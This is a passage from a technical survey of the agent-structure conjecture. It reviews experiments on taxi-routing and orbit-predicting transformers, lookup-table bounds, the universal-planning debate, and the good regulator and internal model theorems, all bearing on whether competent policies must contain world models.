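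They trained one network on 2.9 million shortest paths between these points, another on 31 million "noisy" shortest paths, computed after random changes to the street lengths, and a third on 91 million random walks. No origin-destination pair appeared in both the training and test data.

All three networks did very well by ordinary standards. Between 96% and 99% of their routes for new pairs were valid, and 97% of the shortest-path network's routes were the shortest possible. Nearly 100% of the networks' next-turn predictions were legal.

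Vafa and colleagues then compared pairs of routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination. A network that tracks its position on a correct map should accept the same continuations after both. On a scale where the true map scores 1, the shortest-path network scored 0.10, the noisy one 0.05 and the random-walk one 0.50. They also used the random-walk network to generate routes for 6,400 pairs of origins and destinations, and reconstructed a street map from them. The map contained streets with physically impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets. As a control, they inserted random errors into correct routes at the network's error rate, and the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

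Finally, they forced detours. At each turn, with some probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal turn that still left a way to reach the destination. The table gives the share of valid routes.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained on random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

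When the detour was instead the legal turn to which the network gave the lowest probability, the random-walk network still succeeded 51% of the time at the highest detour rate, and the shortest-path network again never succeeded.

In the shortest-path data, no taxi goes the wrong way and has to recover. A forced detour therefore puts the network in a situation that had almost no probability in its training distribution. The previous section's bound for a change of distribution, K × d, is useless here because K is very large. The shortest-path network was also smaller than the random-walk one and saw far less data, which could explain part of the difference. But the noisy network was the same size as the random-walk one, and its routes failed in the same way under detours.

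The same contrast appeared in the board game Othello, where one network trained on championship games and another trained on synthetic games looked similar on standard tests. When the experimenters forced unusual moves, the synthetic-data network kept producing nearly perfect games, while the championship network failed immediately.

### Looking for the map inside the networks

Later work changes the conclusion about the random-walk network. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, found that one pass through the random-walk data was too little for training to converge. After six passes, an ordinary transformer produced valid routes 85% of the time when random detours were introduced at three quarters of all turns. Also training it to predict its own next internal state raised this to 95%.

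Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internal activations of the original networks. For 99.6% of the intersections they checked in the random-walk network, they could recognise the taxi's position from the activations at least 90% of the time. A simple probe of the activations also predicted which intersection a legal move would lead to, with 89% accuracy at intersections left out of its training. These results come close to the definition of a world model used here. The network also relies on this map, because when they changed its representation of the taxi's position to a different intersection, it usually chose a move that was right for the new one.

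The model's mistakes arise mostly because it loses its place. Its internal representations of thousands of intersections overlap, and the signal for the current one weakens when a taxi has travelled far and still has far to go. Such situations made up 0.1% of states in the training distribution and 5.4% in a rerun of the map-reconstruction test, but they accounted for 57% of the illegal moves in the rerun. Strengthening the position signal by hand raised the share of routes that stayed on real streets from 91.5% to 97.3%. The tangled map that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed was therefore evidence of unreliable navigation rather than a missing map. A policy with a good world model can also fail in rare cases, and an average hides those failures too.

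The networks trained on shortest paths look different inside. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably recognise only 12.7% of intersections in the shortest-path network and 17.1% in the noisy one, and their probe for where a move leads was right 23.5% and 12.2% of the time. But both networks contained a "goal compass", an internal signal for the direction of the destination that influences which way the taxi turns. Heading roughly towards the destination along familiar streets is a good candidate for a narrow heuristic. The evidence that the networks lack a map is weaker than the evidence for the compass. Another kind of probe read the current intersection of the shortest-path network correctly 92% of the time, so that network contains some information about position.

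Beckmann and colleagues conclude that the training data appear to matter most for how well a network models its world. All three networks had passed the same averaged test of legal next turns.

### Predicting orbits without a law of gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network draws on the right model of the world when it learns a new task. They trained a transformer on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions, and its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then trained it further on a small number of examples to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and used a formula-searching program to find the law behind its answers. Five samples of solar systems gave five different laws, none of them Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), where m₁ is the mass of one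 of the two bodies. When they gave the learner the true masses and positions, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

Experiments on Othello found that networks tend to treat different boards alike if the same moves are legal on both. When a network had to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board with the same legal moves as the real one. This is expected when training scores only the next move, because telling such boards apart doesn't immediately improve the score.

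The orbit result doesn't show that the network lacked a world model in the sense used here. Planets move in ellipses, so a system can predict a planet's next position by fitting an ellipse to its past positions, without any notion of force. Kepler described the orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure partly to how the network received positions. Each coordinate was divided into 7,000 bins with unrelated symbols, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours, and it learned this poorly. When they used continuous coordinates and added noise during training, a transformer learned to fit ellipses. When they also restricted it to the most recent positions, it developed an internal representation of Newtonian forces. Several internal methods can therefore predict orbits well, and the network's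 design helped determine which one it learned.

### The case for averaged tests

A defender of averages can accept these examples and still doubt that they matter much. The patched policy proves that a policy without a model can pass an averaged test. It doesn't show that training would ever produce such a policy, since the construction starts with a competent policy and removes some of its competence.

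Standard training also adjusts a network to reduce its error averaged over the training examples, so average competence is the premise trained systems most plausibly satisfy. A theorem that assumes perfect reliability may apply to no system that anyone can build. Once the network gets the common cases right, errors on the remaining 2% still count toward the average, so training continues to reduce them. For a network of limited size, a general method may eventually take less room than storing another thousand exceptions.

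Something like this happened when Beckmann and colleagues trained a smaller network on random walks. After 1,500 training steps, it could identify the full set of legal moves for 87% of intersections, but they could reliably recognise only 9% of individual intersections from its activations. By step 300,000 they could recognise 99.6% of intersections, and the share of its long test routes that stayed on real streets had risen from 3% to 95%. The network seems to have begun with the Othello shortcut of grouping places by their legal moves, then learned to tell those places apart. Its training did not reward having a map, only predicting the next turn, on average, in varied data.

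The second defence is that a realistic distribution may be too broad for shortcuts. Thane Ruthenis, who wanted the word "robustly" in Wentworth's conjecture, argues along these lines in *What Environment Properties Select Agents For World-Modeling?*. He assumes that an action that works well in one situation is more likely to work in another the more similar the two are. A system with limited memory can store good responses to a limited number of situations and handle a new one by borrowing from the closest match. But in a varied enough environment, a typical new situation will be too far from all the stored ones for borrowing to work, even if they are spread out as well as possible. The system then faces pressure to infer the state of its environment from what it observes and work out a response to that state.

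The averaged version of his condition is easy to state. Suppose a memory holds M responses, and each is good enough for situations with a total probability of at most q. Together they cover at most Mq of the probability. If regret is at least c everywhere else, average regret is at least

c × (1 − Mq).

A table of a million stored responses, each covering one situation in a hundred million, has average regret of at least 0.495 when c = 0.5. It would fail any averaged test with a reasonable threshold. This result depends on how small the memory is, how strict the threshold is and how quickly good actions change from one situation to the next.

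Ruthenis acknowledges that nobody has a suitable measure of similarity between environments. If all the galaxies outside the Solar System swapped places, the universe would be physically very different, but the best plan for an AI system on Earth would hardly change. Having aliens rather than humans build the system would be a smaller physical difference, but the best plan would be quite different. He says he isn't sure which environments and measures satisfy his assumption.

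The condition also rules out only stored responses. The wall-follower stores nothing about particular mazes, so an averaged test excludes it only if looped mazes are common enough. Testing many different cases is therefore not enough, and defending averaged tests requires a distribution in which every simple rule fails often. Some theorems do show that a world model can be extracted from average competence, under strong assumptions about which goals the distribution includes.

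Realistic data may leave out situations that competent people avoid. Real drivers mostly take efficient routes and championship players mostly make sensible moves, and in the experiments by Vafa and colleagues, networks trained on these kinds of data were fragile. Random walks and synthetic games worked better because they included those situations.

Even where the environment favours world models, Ruthenis hesitates to claim that it also favours search. Once a system has worked out what state it is in, the part that picks the action might compute it directly, as a calculator does, rather than by comparing plans.

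## What good performance in every environment rules out

Requiring low regret in every environment rules out the patched policies of the previous section, because a policy fails if the robot drives down the stairs in even one job. It doesn't rule out lookup tables, since a table that lists a passing policy's action after every possible history also passes.

A lookup table needs a finite list of histories, but it can cover infinitely many environments. A robot that makes twenty yes-or-no observations can encounter only about a million sequences, however many buildings it might be in. If it then has to choose between two doors, the table needs one bit per sequence and fits in 128 kilobytes. A hundred yes-or-no observations, as many as a ten-by-ten black-and-white image contains, can form about 1.3 × 10³⁰ sequences. A computer writing a billion rows a second would take forty trillion years to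 list them.

Worst-case competence therefore rules out lookup tables only when combined with a limit on size, such as the cap on description length in Altair's formalism. How tight the cap must be depends on how much the tables can be compressed.

### The shortest possible table

Alfred Harwood derived a bound in *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* (2025). He imagines a black box that maps strings to strings, and a tester who can't look inside but knows the length of the program it runs. A program that computes x + 1 has the same length whether the tester tries one input or a million, but a lookup table has to grow with every input it gets right.

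Suppose the box has answered 100 questions correctly, and every question and every answer is a different string of a billion bits. Written out in full, the table takes 200 billion bits. But the box could store a short codeword for each of the 200 strings, along with a program that translates between codewords and strings. Let m be the number of entries in the table, counting questions and answers separately, and let nᵢ be the number of times the i-th distinct entry occurs. If its codeword has lᵢ bits, the table takes Σ nᵢ lᵢ bits. The codewords can't all be short. A program that reads them one after another without separators can tell them apart only if

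Σ 2^(−lᵢ) ≤ 1,

a condition that information theorists call the Kraft–McMillan inequality. Minimising the total length under this condition gives lᵢ = log₂(m/nᵢ), so the shortest possible table has

L_min = Σ nᵢ log₂(m/nᵢ)

bits. For the 200 different strings this comes to about 1,500 bits. The bound is very generous to tables, since it leaves out both the program that decodes the entries and the one that searches through them. A box that gives all the right answers with a program shorter than L_min can't contain a table of them.

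In Harwood's example, the box seems to add a thousand zeros to the end of whatever string it receives, and its program is a million bits long. If all the questions and answers are different, the tester can rule out a lookup table after about 31,500 correct answers.

Policies are harder to test than this because they usually have far more possible histories than actions, and, as Harwood notes, functions that send many inputs to the same output can be stored in a smaller table. With two equally frequent actions, his formula gives k × (log₂ k + 3) bits for k histories. The million-bit program then has to act correctly on about 53,500 histories before the tester can rule out a table. A neural network with a billion 16-bit parameters would have to act correctly on about half a billion.

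Even these figures are too low to rule out some tables. Harwood defines a lookup table as a list that stores every input and output. The 128-kilobyte table above stores only the outputs, because the position of each bit identifies the sequence it belongs to. It takes up about a million bits, instead of the 24 million given by the formula. To rule out such tables too, a tester needs more correct answers than the program has bits.

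If a policy only has to handle a few situations, a table that lists them may take less space than a general program.

Commenters on Harwood's post objected that tables and computations lie on a spectrum. A program might reduce its input to a remainder, or scramble it into a short index, and look up the result in a small table. Harwood accepted that such hybrids exist and gave the example of a function that squares the last digit of a number. A program can get this right for every whole number by isolating the digit and looking it up in a list of ten squares. He counts this as computing the function, since the step that isolates the digit captures something true about it. He also agreed that a tester who wants to exclude tables anywhere inside a program can rely only on the number of distinct outputs. For a policy, that is the number of actions, perhaps four for a maze robot, so the stricter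 version of the bound is useless for policies.

Another commenter doubted that the distinction between tables and algorithms mattered in practice. Harwood gave a good reason to care about tables, replying that people and language models can encounter far more inputs than they could store, so a table must fail on some of them, while a computation need not. The commenter still thought the distinction mattered much less than which algorithm a program uses, and added that almost all real programs mix the two. Harwood thought this was fair. The commenter's point raises a problem for the agent-structure conjecture, because a limit on program length does not exclude the wall-follower, whose program is very short.

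### When the world outgrows the table

In *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured*, Winter Cross, a Dovetail fellow, obtains a structural result without specifying a particular length for the policy. Dovetail lists a February 2026 talk by Cross on the result.

The setting is an endless sequence of finite environments E₁, E₂, E₃ and so on, each of which contains the one before. The states and transitions of a smaller environment carry over unchanged into the larger ones, so no action leads from the old part into the new, and Cross pictures each enlargement as a layer around the outside. Every environment has a finite list of goals, which also carries over. A task consists of a goal and a starting state. The score of a policy π in the k-th environment is the sum of its success probabilities over all the tasks there:

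S(π, k) = Σ P(π achieves goal g from state s).

The score never falls as k grows, because enlargements only add tasks. Cross calls one policy more robust than another if its score grows faster. This growth can range from zero to the growth in the number of tasks.

Now take a table with finitely many rows and a default action d. Each row records a goal and a starting state along with a history, so the rows mention only a finite number of tasks, say c. On any other task the table never finds a matching row at any step, and takes action d throughout. Its score therefore obeys

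S(table, k) ≤ c + S(always d, k).

However large it is, a table can never lead the policy that always takes its default action by more than a fixed amount.

Suppose a robot reads a room number and has to go left if the number is even and right if it is odd. The k-th environment contains rooms 1 to k. The robot uses a table that stores the correct direction for the first hundred rooms, and it goes left in all other rooms.

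| Rooms | Always left | Table of 100 rows | Reading the last digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 550 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 500,050 | 1,000,000 |

Cross compares scores in big-O notation, which ignores constant factors. By that standard k and k/2 grow equally fast, so the robot that reads the last digit is no more robust than one that always goes left. But the inequality still shows that the digit-reading robot isn't a table, because its lead over each constant action grows without limit.

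To learn more about a policy's interior, Cross has to assume something about how it works, and assumes it is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. The machine reads its input one symbol at a time, and each symbol moves it from its current state to the next. In Cross's version, every state has an action attached. The machine reads a string that encodes the goal, the starting state and the history so far, then takes the action attached to the state it ends in.

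A table gives its default action on all but finitely many inputs, so a policy that isn't a table must give each of at least two actions on infinitely many inputs. If a machine with fifty internal states carries out such a policy, it must enter some state twice, and so go round a loop, whenever it reads a string of fifty or more symbols. Only finitely many strings are shorter than that, so each of the two actions must come at the end of some string that takes the machine round a loop.

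Cross's proof supports the claim that the machine's loops lead to at least two different actions, but not Cross's slightly stronger conclusion that the machine has at least two distinct loops, one for each action. For example, a machine with two internal states can tell whether the number of marks in a row is odd or even by switching states at every mark, and its single loop passes through both actions. The automaton for a table also has a loop, which it enters when it runs out of rows, but only the default action can follow that loop.

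Cross's premise differs from both worst-case and average competence. Dividing the score by the number of tasks gives an average success rate in which all tasks in E_k count equally, but each task's weight shrinks as E_k grows, so the tasks that a table covers count for less and less. Under a fixed distribution those tasks would keep their probability, so a table that covers 98% of the cases can pass an averaged test. The premise also doesn't require success on every task, since the score of a policy that fails every second task can still have the fastest possible growth. Worst-case competence is a stronger condition, because a policy with regret of at most δ on every task always has at least 1 − δ of the best possible score. The theorem therefore covers such a policy wherever each constant action falls further and further behind that level.

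No finite test can establish the premise, because a lookup table could perform perfectly in every environment of a given size. The conclusion is also modest, since the digit-reader has no floor plan and does not search. If 1% of the mazes of each size trap the wall-follower, its score still grows almost as fast as the best policy's, while a robot that only goes north gets stuck in nearly all mazes. The wall-follower therefore counts as robust, and it has the loops that the theorem predicts, because it reacts to the latest touch however long its history is.

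Cross acknowledges that the loops are far from agency and reads them as a sign that the policy exploits some pattern in how its actions relate to its goals. The result also holds when a single environment keeps gaining goals, when the environments are separate instead of nested, and when the policy is a pushdown automaton, which adds a stack of symbols to the finite machine. Cross suggests that stronger assumptions about the environment might force a policy to contain something like a world model or a search process.

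### The dispute over universal plans

AI researchers had argued about table-like policies decades earlier. In 1987 Marcel Schoppers coined the term "universal plan" for a scheme in which a robot looks up its current situation in a kind of table and takes the action listed there, without stopping to plan. Ginsberg (1989) argued in *Universal Planning* that such a plan would be impossibly large.

He compares the number of possible plans with the number of circuits that could carry them out. A robot has n yes-or-no sensors and a actuators, connected by two-input logic gates. If every combination of sensor readings can occur, there are 2ⁿ situations and (2^a)^(2ⁿ) possible plans. There are at most 16^g × (g + n)^(2g + a) circuits with g gates, because each gate is one of 16 types, and each gate input and each actuator takes its signal from one of the g gates or n sensors. Setting the two counts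 equal gives the number of gates that a typical plan needs. With one actuator, that is about 31,000 gates for twenty sensors and about 7 × 10²⁷ for a hundred. Using coarser actions doesn't lower these numbers, because a typical plan that decides only whether to act still needs this many gates.

Ginsberg illustrated the problem with a robot that has to stack nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". The blocks can stand in more than 362,880 (9!) arrangements, and a universal plan needs an action for each of them. In chess, a plan to win by attacking the queen would have to cover every reply the opponent might make, including the bad ones.

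However, the count applies to arbitrary plans, and Ginsberg saw that this was a problem for his own side. A computer running a planning program is also a collection of gates, so the same reasoning seems to show that planning is impossible. He answered that people do manage to figure out what to do, that a program might copy their methods, and that this depends partly on the environment behaving predictably.

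David Chapman's *Penguins Can Make Cake* (1989) bases its reply on that predictability. By Ginsberg's count, vision would also be impossible, because a picture has so many pixels, and so would ordinary business data processing. Neither task is an arbitrary function, since many conceivable inputs never occur and a program can sort the rest into categories with little computation. Unlike a universal plan, Pengi, a program Chapman wrote with Phil Agre to play a video game without plans, also keeps some memory between steps, so it can act differently on identical sensor readings. Chapman cited a result by John Tsotsos that a small amount of memory reduces the circuitry for certain visual tasks from exponential to linear in the number of pixels.

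Chapman spent a day writing Blockhead, a program that copies any stack of blocks it is shown. His demonstration used 45 blocks, which can stand in 45! arrangements, or about 10⁵⁶. Blockhead acts correctly in all of them, and the circuit that chooses its actions has 152 gates.

Blockhead works by moving five markers around an image of the scene. It places one on the bottom block of the stack to be copied and uses another to find a block with the same label. It moves a third up from that block to check whether anything is on top of it. If so, Blockhead moves the top block to the table and checks again. Once the block is clear, Blockhead puts it in place, moves the first marker up one block and repeats the process until that marker reaches empty space. The program treats all blocks in the way alike, so it never has to distinguish between the many piles they could form. Chapman says Blockhead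 has no world model and doesn't need one, because almost everything in such a model would be irrelevant to the task.

This is strong evidence against the idea that worst-case competence over a huge class of environments requires a model or a search over plans. One weakness is that the 152 gates are not the whole program. The visual system finds labels and signals to the circuit when two markers coincide, and in Chapman's implementation it reads the block data directly instead of processing an image. Ginsberg had already criticized Nils Nilsson, another researcher in the debate, for making a similar problem easy by giving the robot sensors designed for it. Chapman answers that nearly all of his visual operations are general-purpose and that there is evidence that human vision has them. Even if the visual system does much of the computation, the whole program is tiny compared to a table of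 10⁵⁶ rows.

The more important weakness is that Blockhead can see everything. It doesn't have to remember or predict what is under a pile, because it can look. A robot that had to copy a stack it saw yesterday in another room could not look at the stack while copying it.

Schoppers's *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (1989) answers that universal plans store responses for *classes* of situations. They use more space to save time, and he thought some extra space was worth it. *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (1989) separates plans that specify an action for every situation from those that mainly store the results of earlier planning. The second kind covers only some situations, so something else must handle the rest.

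Ginsberg had objected to approximately correct plans only for some tasks. In his original article he accepted them for tasks like playing a video game, where speed matters more than flexibility. He thought they were too restrictive for cognitive tasks, which he proposed to define as those where an agent should be able to do better by thinking longer. He also said that he would not try to argue against planning in advance for "all the reasonably likely contingencies". His counting argument is therefore about competence in every situation and does not address average competence.

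### Classes that no policy can pass

Enlarging the class of environments makes it harder for lookup tables and narrow heuristics to succeed, but the class can become so broad that no policy is competent in every environment. A theorem that every worst-case competent policy contains a world model is then vacuously true and uninformative, because it is equally true that every such policy lacks one.

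Irreversible mistakes make it easy to construct classes of environments in which no agent can do well everywhere. Suppose a robot faces two identical doors, one leading to a room where it can do useful work for a thousand steps and the other to a pit. In a second environment the doors are swapped. The robot can do no better than toss a coin, as with the two mazes that look identical from the inside, so its worst-case regret is 1/2. With ten doors, nine pits and one environment for each possible location of the room, it is 0.9.

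If the robot could climb out of the pit in ten steps, it could then try the other door, losing about ten steps out of a thousand. Its regret would be at most 0.01, and a longer working day would reduce it further. If the robot can't climb out, a longer day doesn't reduce its regret.

A weaker requirement is that the policy eventually does as well as possible from wherever it has ended up. A robot in the pit meets this requirement, because every policy scores zero from then on. But suppose a robot has steady work and a button it has never pressed. In one environment the button permanently doubles the robot's output, in another it destroys the robot, and the robot can only find out which by pressing it. A robot that never presses the button falls short forever in the first environment. To meet the requirement in both environments, it must eventually press the button, which destroys it in the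 second. A theorem with this premise would be about policies that take fatal risks to learn about their environment, which hardly anyone would call competent.

The obvious remedy is to leave out environments with unannounced traps, or to put a warning sign on every pit. Signs make low regret possible again, but only if the robot responds to them, so a policy that ignores its observations will fail. However, both remedies narrow the class of environments, which makes simple rules more likely to pass.

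Even when a good policy exists, finding it may be infeasible. Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021), in *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, studied a learner that can practise in many similar environments to find one policy that does well on average across them. Under their strong similarity condition, Weak Proximity, the environments share the same states and actions, their rewards and transition probabilities differ only slightly, and a single policy is close to optimal in all of them from the common starting state. For example, a robot arm might face a set of tasks that each have several acceptable target positions, with one target acceptable in every task.

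They prove that, for some families of environments satisfying this condition, no efficient learner can succeed, where "efficient" means that the number of queries grows no faster than a polynomial in the number of actions, the length of a run and the number of features that describe a state and action. The result holds even if the learner can ask what would happen after any action in any state and can solve each environment quickly on its own. With the robot arm, solving the tasks separately might not be enough because the learner could find a different acceptable target each time and miss the one that all the tasks share.

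In this result, "worst case" refers to the hardest family of environments for the learner, which is not what it means in the conjecture. The policy only has to do well on average within a family. The result means that training may never produce a policy that does well in every environment. It doesn't make the premise of a selection theorem empty, because such a policy exists by assumption.

An efficient method does exist if actions have predictable effects and a stronger condition holds, which Malik and colleagues call Strong Proximity. This demanding condition requires one policy to be near-optimal in every environment from every state, not just from the start. In the taxi experiments, the networks trained only on shortest paths did well from the start of a route but badly after a detour.

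### Realistic worlds

When Wentworth set out what he would accept as a disproof of his conjecture, he anticipated arguments that rely on overly broad classes of environments. He compared them to a "proof" that learning is impossible because some very general class of functions takes exponentially many examples to learn. The mathematics is sound, but people still learn, because the functions they encounter aren't arbitrary. A disproof should therefore still work when restricted to environments with realistic structure, such as causes that act through space and time, a finite speed for information, and physical laws that are the same everywhere. His model for such a disproof is Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which Gödel proved for one system of arithmetic but whose proof carries over to any other that is expressive enough.

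Under this standard, several results in this section no longer count as disproofs. Ginsberg's count assumes that every combination of sensor readings can occur, which is false of any real camera. The two-door example depends on traps that nothing in the robot's experience could help it recognise, whereas most real pits are recognisable. But Wentworth doesn't say how much of the class of environments to exclude, and people sometimes meet dangers they can't recognise, such as an unfamiliar poisonous mushroom. A worst-case requirement with a strict threshold could still be impossible to meet in a realistic class.

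A proof must also apply to realistic environments, which means allowing for hidden state and covering environments with exponentially many states. Cross's theorem doesn't allow for hidden state. Blockhead's world has no hidden state either, so Chapman's program can't count as a refutation of the conjecture, even though it is correct in all 10⁵⁶ arrangements.

Realistic structure also favours simple routines, however. Because influences travel at a finite speed, most of the world's present state doesn't affect what happens around a robot in the next second, so a simple routine can ignore it, much as Blockhead ignores everything in its scene except a few marked points. A proof of the conjecture needs environments that are regular enough for some policy of limited size to succeed in all of them, but that have enough hidden state or variety in the goals that no fixed routine succeeds.

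## Proofs that assume competence on every goal or shift

Blockhead can handle 10⁵⁶ arrangements of blocks because one routine works for all of them. A proof that competence requires a model therefore has to vary something that changes which action is right, such as the goal, the machine being controlled or the causes behind what a policy observes. Control theorists have looked for such proofs since the 1970s, but the most famous result from that decade varies none of these.

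### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, set out to show that anything that keeps a system under control must contain a model of it. They hoped the result would give neuroscience a theoretical foundation, because the brain regulates an organism's survival.

Their setting has three random quantities. The system's state S follows one fixed probability distribution, the regulator responds with R, and S and R together determine an outcome Z. For a thermostat, S could be the weather, R the heating and Z the room temperature. The regulator succeeds if it minimizes the entropy of Z, a measure of how spread out the outcomes are.

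The theorem states that the simplest of the best regulators chooses its response R from the system's state S by a fixed rule. Suppose that in some state a regulator tosses a coin between two responses that lead to different outcomes. It could make the outcomes less spread out by always choosing the response whose outcome is more common overall, so it isn't one of the best. A best regulator may still toss a coin between responses that lead to the same outcome, but Conant and Ashby count this as needless complexity. Removing it leaves exactly one response for each state.

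Alfred Harwood works through a case with three equally likely states in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*. A regulator that randomises in one of the states gets the usual outcome five times in six, so the entropy of the outcome is 0.65 bits. Without the randomness it gets that outcome every time, and the entropy is zero.

Conant and Ashby use "model" to mean only this fixed rule from S to R, and the rule can be trivial. Harwood notes that a regulator with the same response to every state can count as good, and he doesn't think it sensible to call it a model of anything. If turning left leads out of every maze, "always turn left" is a model of the mazes by this definition. Low entropy is also an odd standard of success, since a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350°F meets it.

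The regulator also sees S directly, as John Wentworth points out in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), so it has nothing to infer. He extended the result to regulators that receive only clues about the state and maximise expected utility. The simplest optimal regulator behaves exactly like one that calculates the probability of each state from the clues, discards the clues and acts on the probabilities. Wentworth wasn't sure whether this also holds when simplicity is measured by entropy, but Harwood later proved a version for that case in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*. Wentworth stresses that a regulator can behave this way without calculating the probabilities internally. He later refused to accept this kind of equivalence as a solution to the agent-like structure problem.

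There is also practical evidence against a broad reading of the theorem. In *A “Good Regulator Theorem” for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) report that artificial life researchers have produced many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model.

### Remembering enough for any game

Wentworth's repair adds a second round of information. Suppose a robot hears a weather forecast in the morning, and in the afternoon someone offers to sell it a ticket that pays $1 if it rains the next day. If the ticket always costs 50 cents, the robot only has to remember whether the chance of rain was above one half, which takes a single bit. If the price can be anything up to $1, the robot has to remember the chance itself, because for any two forecasts, such as 60% and 70%, there is a price between them at which buying is right under one and wrong under the other.

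In Wentworth's version, later information "chooses the game" that the regulator has to play, as the price does here. He calls a set of games sufficiently rich if, for any two different probability distributions over the system's states, at least one game has a different best strategy under each. If two forecasts imply different probabilities, some game requires different decisions, so the regulator's memory must differ too. If they imply the same probabilities, every game requires the same decisions, so a memory that holds as little as possible doesn't distinguish them. The contents of the memory therefore match the probabilities one to one.

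Each condition matters. If all the information arrived at once, the robot could act on it without storing anything. If memory were unlimited, the robot might store the forecast word for word, which would include the probability along with a lot of irrelevant detail. If there were only one price, the robot would need to store only one bit.

The proof also requires perfect decisions. At zero regret, average and worst-case competence are the same across all environments with positive probability. If some regret is allowed, the memory can be coarser. A robot that rounds every forecast to the nearest 10% loses at most 5 cents per ticket in expectation, whatever price the seller sets, and its memory has only eleven possible states.

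Wentworth's repaired theorem comes much closer than the original to requiring a world model, but the memory only has to contain the probabilities of the world's possible states. The robot's memory can include the chance of rain without including what any of the robot's actions would do.

### Regulation that survives changes in the machine

The internal model principle, a result from control theory, does vary the system. Imagine a car whose speed in km/h is twice its throttle setting minus the effect of the slope. On a hill with an effect of 20, the throttle must be 60 to reach 100 km/h. One cruise control measures the slope and calculates this setting. Another measures only the speed and keeps adjusting the throttle by an amount proportional to the shortfall.

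Both controllers hold the car at 100 km/h. If the car is then loaded so that each unit of throttle adds only 1.8 km/h, the calculating controller still sets the throttle to 60, and the speed drops to 88 km/h. The other controller keeps raising the throttle until the shortfall is zero, which happens at about 66.7, and the car returns to 100 km/h.

Francis and Wonham (1975), in *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators*, proved that a linear regulator can keep working after small changes in the system's parameters only if it uses feedback from the quantity it regulates and its feedback loop contains a model of how outside signals behave over time. These signals include disturbances, such as the slope, and the targets the regulator must follow. In the car, the model is easy to miss because it consists only of keeping the throttle constant when there is no shortfall, just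 as a steady slope stays constant. If the road rose and fell in regular waves, the controller would need an internal oscillation with the same period.

Wonham (2018) asserts that, for a very general class of systems, perfect regulation implies an internal model if the regulator uses feedback from its errors. If regulation must also survive changes in the system (the robustness condition), the use of error feedback follows and need not be assumed. Perfect regulation alone implies neither error feedback nor an internal model. The calculating controller, for example, regulates the unloaded car perfectly without using its errors or modelling how slopes change.

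The principle assumes competence on every system close enough to the original one, so it is a worst-case result over a small neighbourhood. Robustness requires a model of the disturbance but not of the car, because the robust controller doesn't contain the figure of 2 or 1.8, whereas the fragile one depends on it.

### Every shift in the causes

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) assumes much more robustness and shows that much more can be recovered from the agent's behavior. It describes the environment as a causal Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables directly influence which others, together with the probabilities involved. The agent observes some of the variables, makes one decision and receives a utility that depends on the decision and the environment. The theorem assumes the decision has no effect on the environmental variables that matter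 for the utility. For example, a doctor's guess about a diagnosis doesn't change the disease.

The agent then has to cope with shifts, which are mixtures of local interventions on the environment's variables. A *local intervention* replaces a variable's value with a fixed function of that value, regardless of the other variables. For example, it might set the variable to a particular value, add a constant to it, or turn every yes into a no. A mixture applies one intervention with some probability and another the rest of the time. Richens and Everitt require the agent's expected utility to be within δ of the best achievable after every such mixture, including those that affect variables the agent can't see. Here regret is the difference in expected utility, not the ratio.

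For example, suppose that 60% of the patients on a ward have an infection, and that 90% of infected patients and 10% of the others have a fever. The hospital gives every patient a pill that removes fever, then tells a doctor about the pill and asks her to guess who is infected. If infection causes fever, 60% of the patients are still infected, so the best guess is that each patient is infected. If fever caused infection, the pill would cut infections to 14%, the rate among patients without a fever, and the best guess would be that each patient is not infected. Records from before the pill would look the same in both cases, but the best guesses after it depend on which one causes the other.

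A tester can use mixtures to work out the probabilities. Suppose the hospital also cures a randomly chosen share q of the patients. The share still infected is 0.6 × (1 − q), which falls to one half when q is 1/6. If the tester raises q and sees the doctor's guess switch at that point, they can calculate the original 60%.

Richens and Everitt systematically look for the mixtures of shifts at which the best decision changes. If the agent is optimal after every shift, its policy determines the complete causal diagram and the joint distribution of all the variables that influence the utility, including causal relations between variables the agent never observes. If the agent's regret is at most δ, the recovered probabilities have errors that grow linearly in δ when δ is small, and weak causal links may be missing. They also prove a converse, that an accurate enough causal model is sufficient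 for low regret after such shifts.

The theorems hold for "almost all" tasks, with exceptions that depend on exact numerical coincidences. In one exception, a variable changes how much the utility fluctuates but never its average, so the best decision doesn't depend on it. The theorems also assume that some change in the environment changes the best policy, which matters more for the agent-structure conjecture. They therefore don't cover tasks in which one routine is best whatever happens, as in Blockhead's world.

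The requirement is still very demanding, since few agents face every possible intervention on every variable. Richens and Everitt expect that coping with fewer shifts would still reveal some causal knowledge. The theorem doesn't cover decisions that affect the environment, such as a robot's moves through a maze, but they expect the proof to extend to these.

### Betting on a gate

*General agents contain world models* does cover such robots. It keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal. The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and its transition probabilities, the chances that an action in one state leads to another, never change. Every state is reachable from every other, so the environment has none of the pits that made worst-case competence impossible in the last section. The policy sees the current state and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances.

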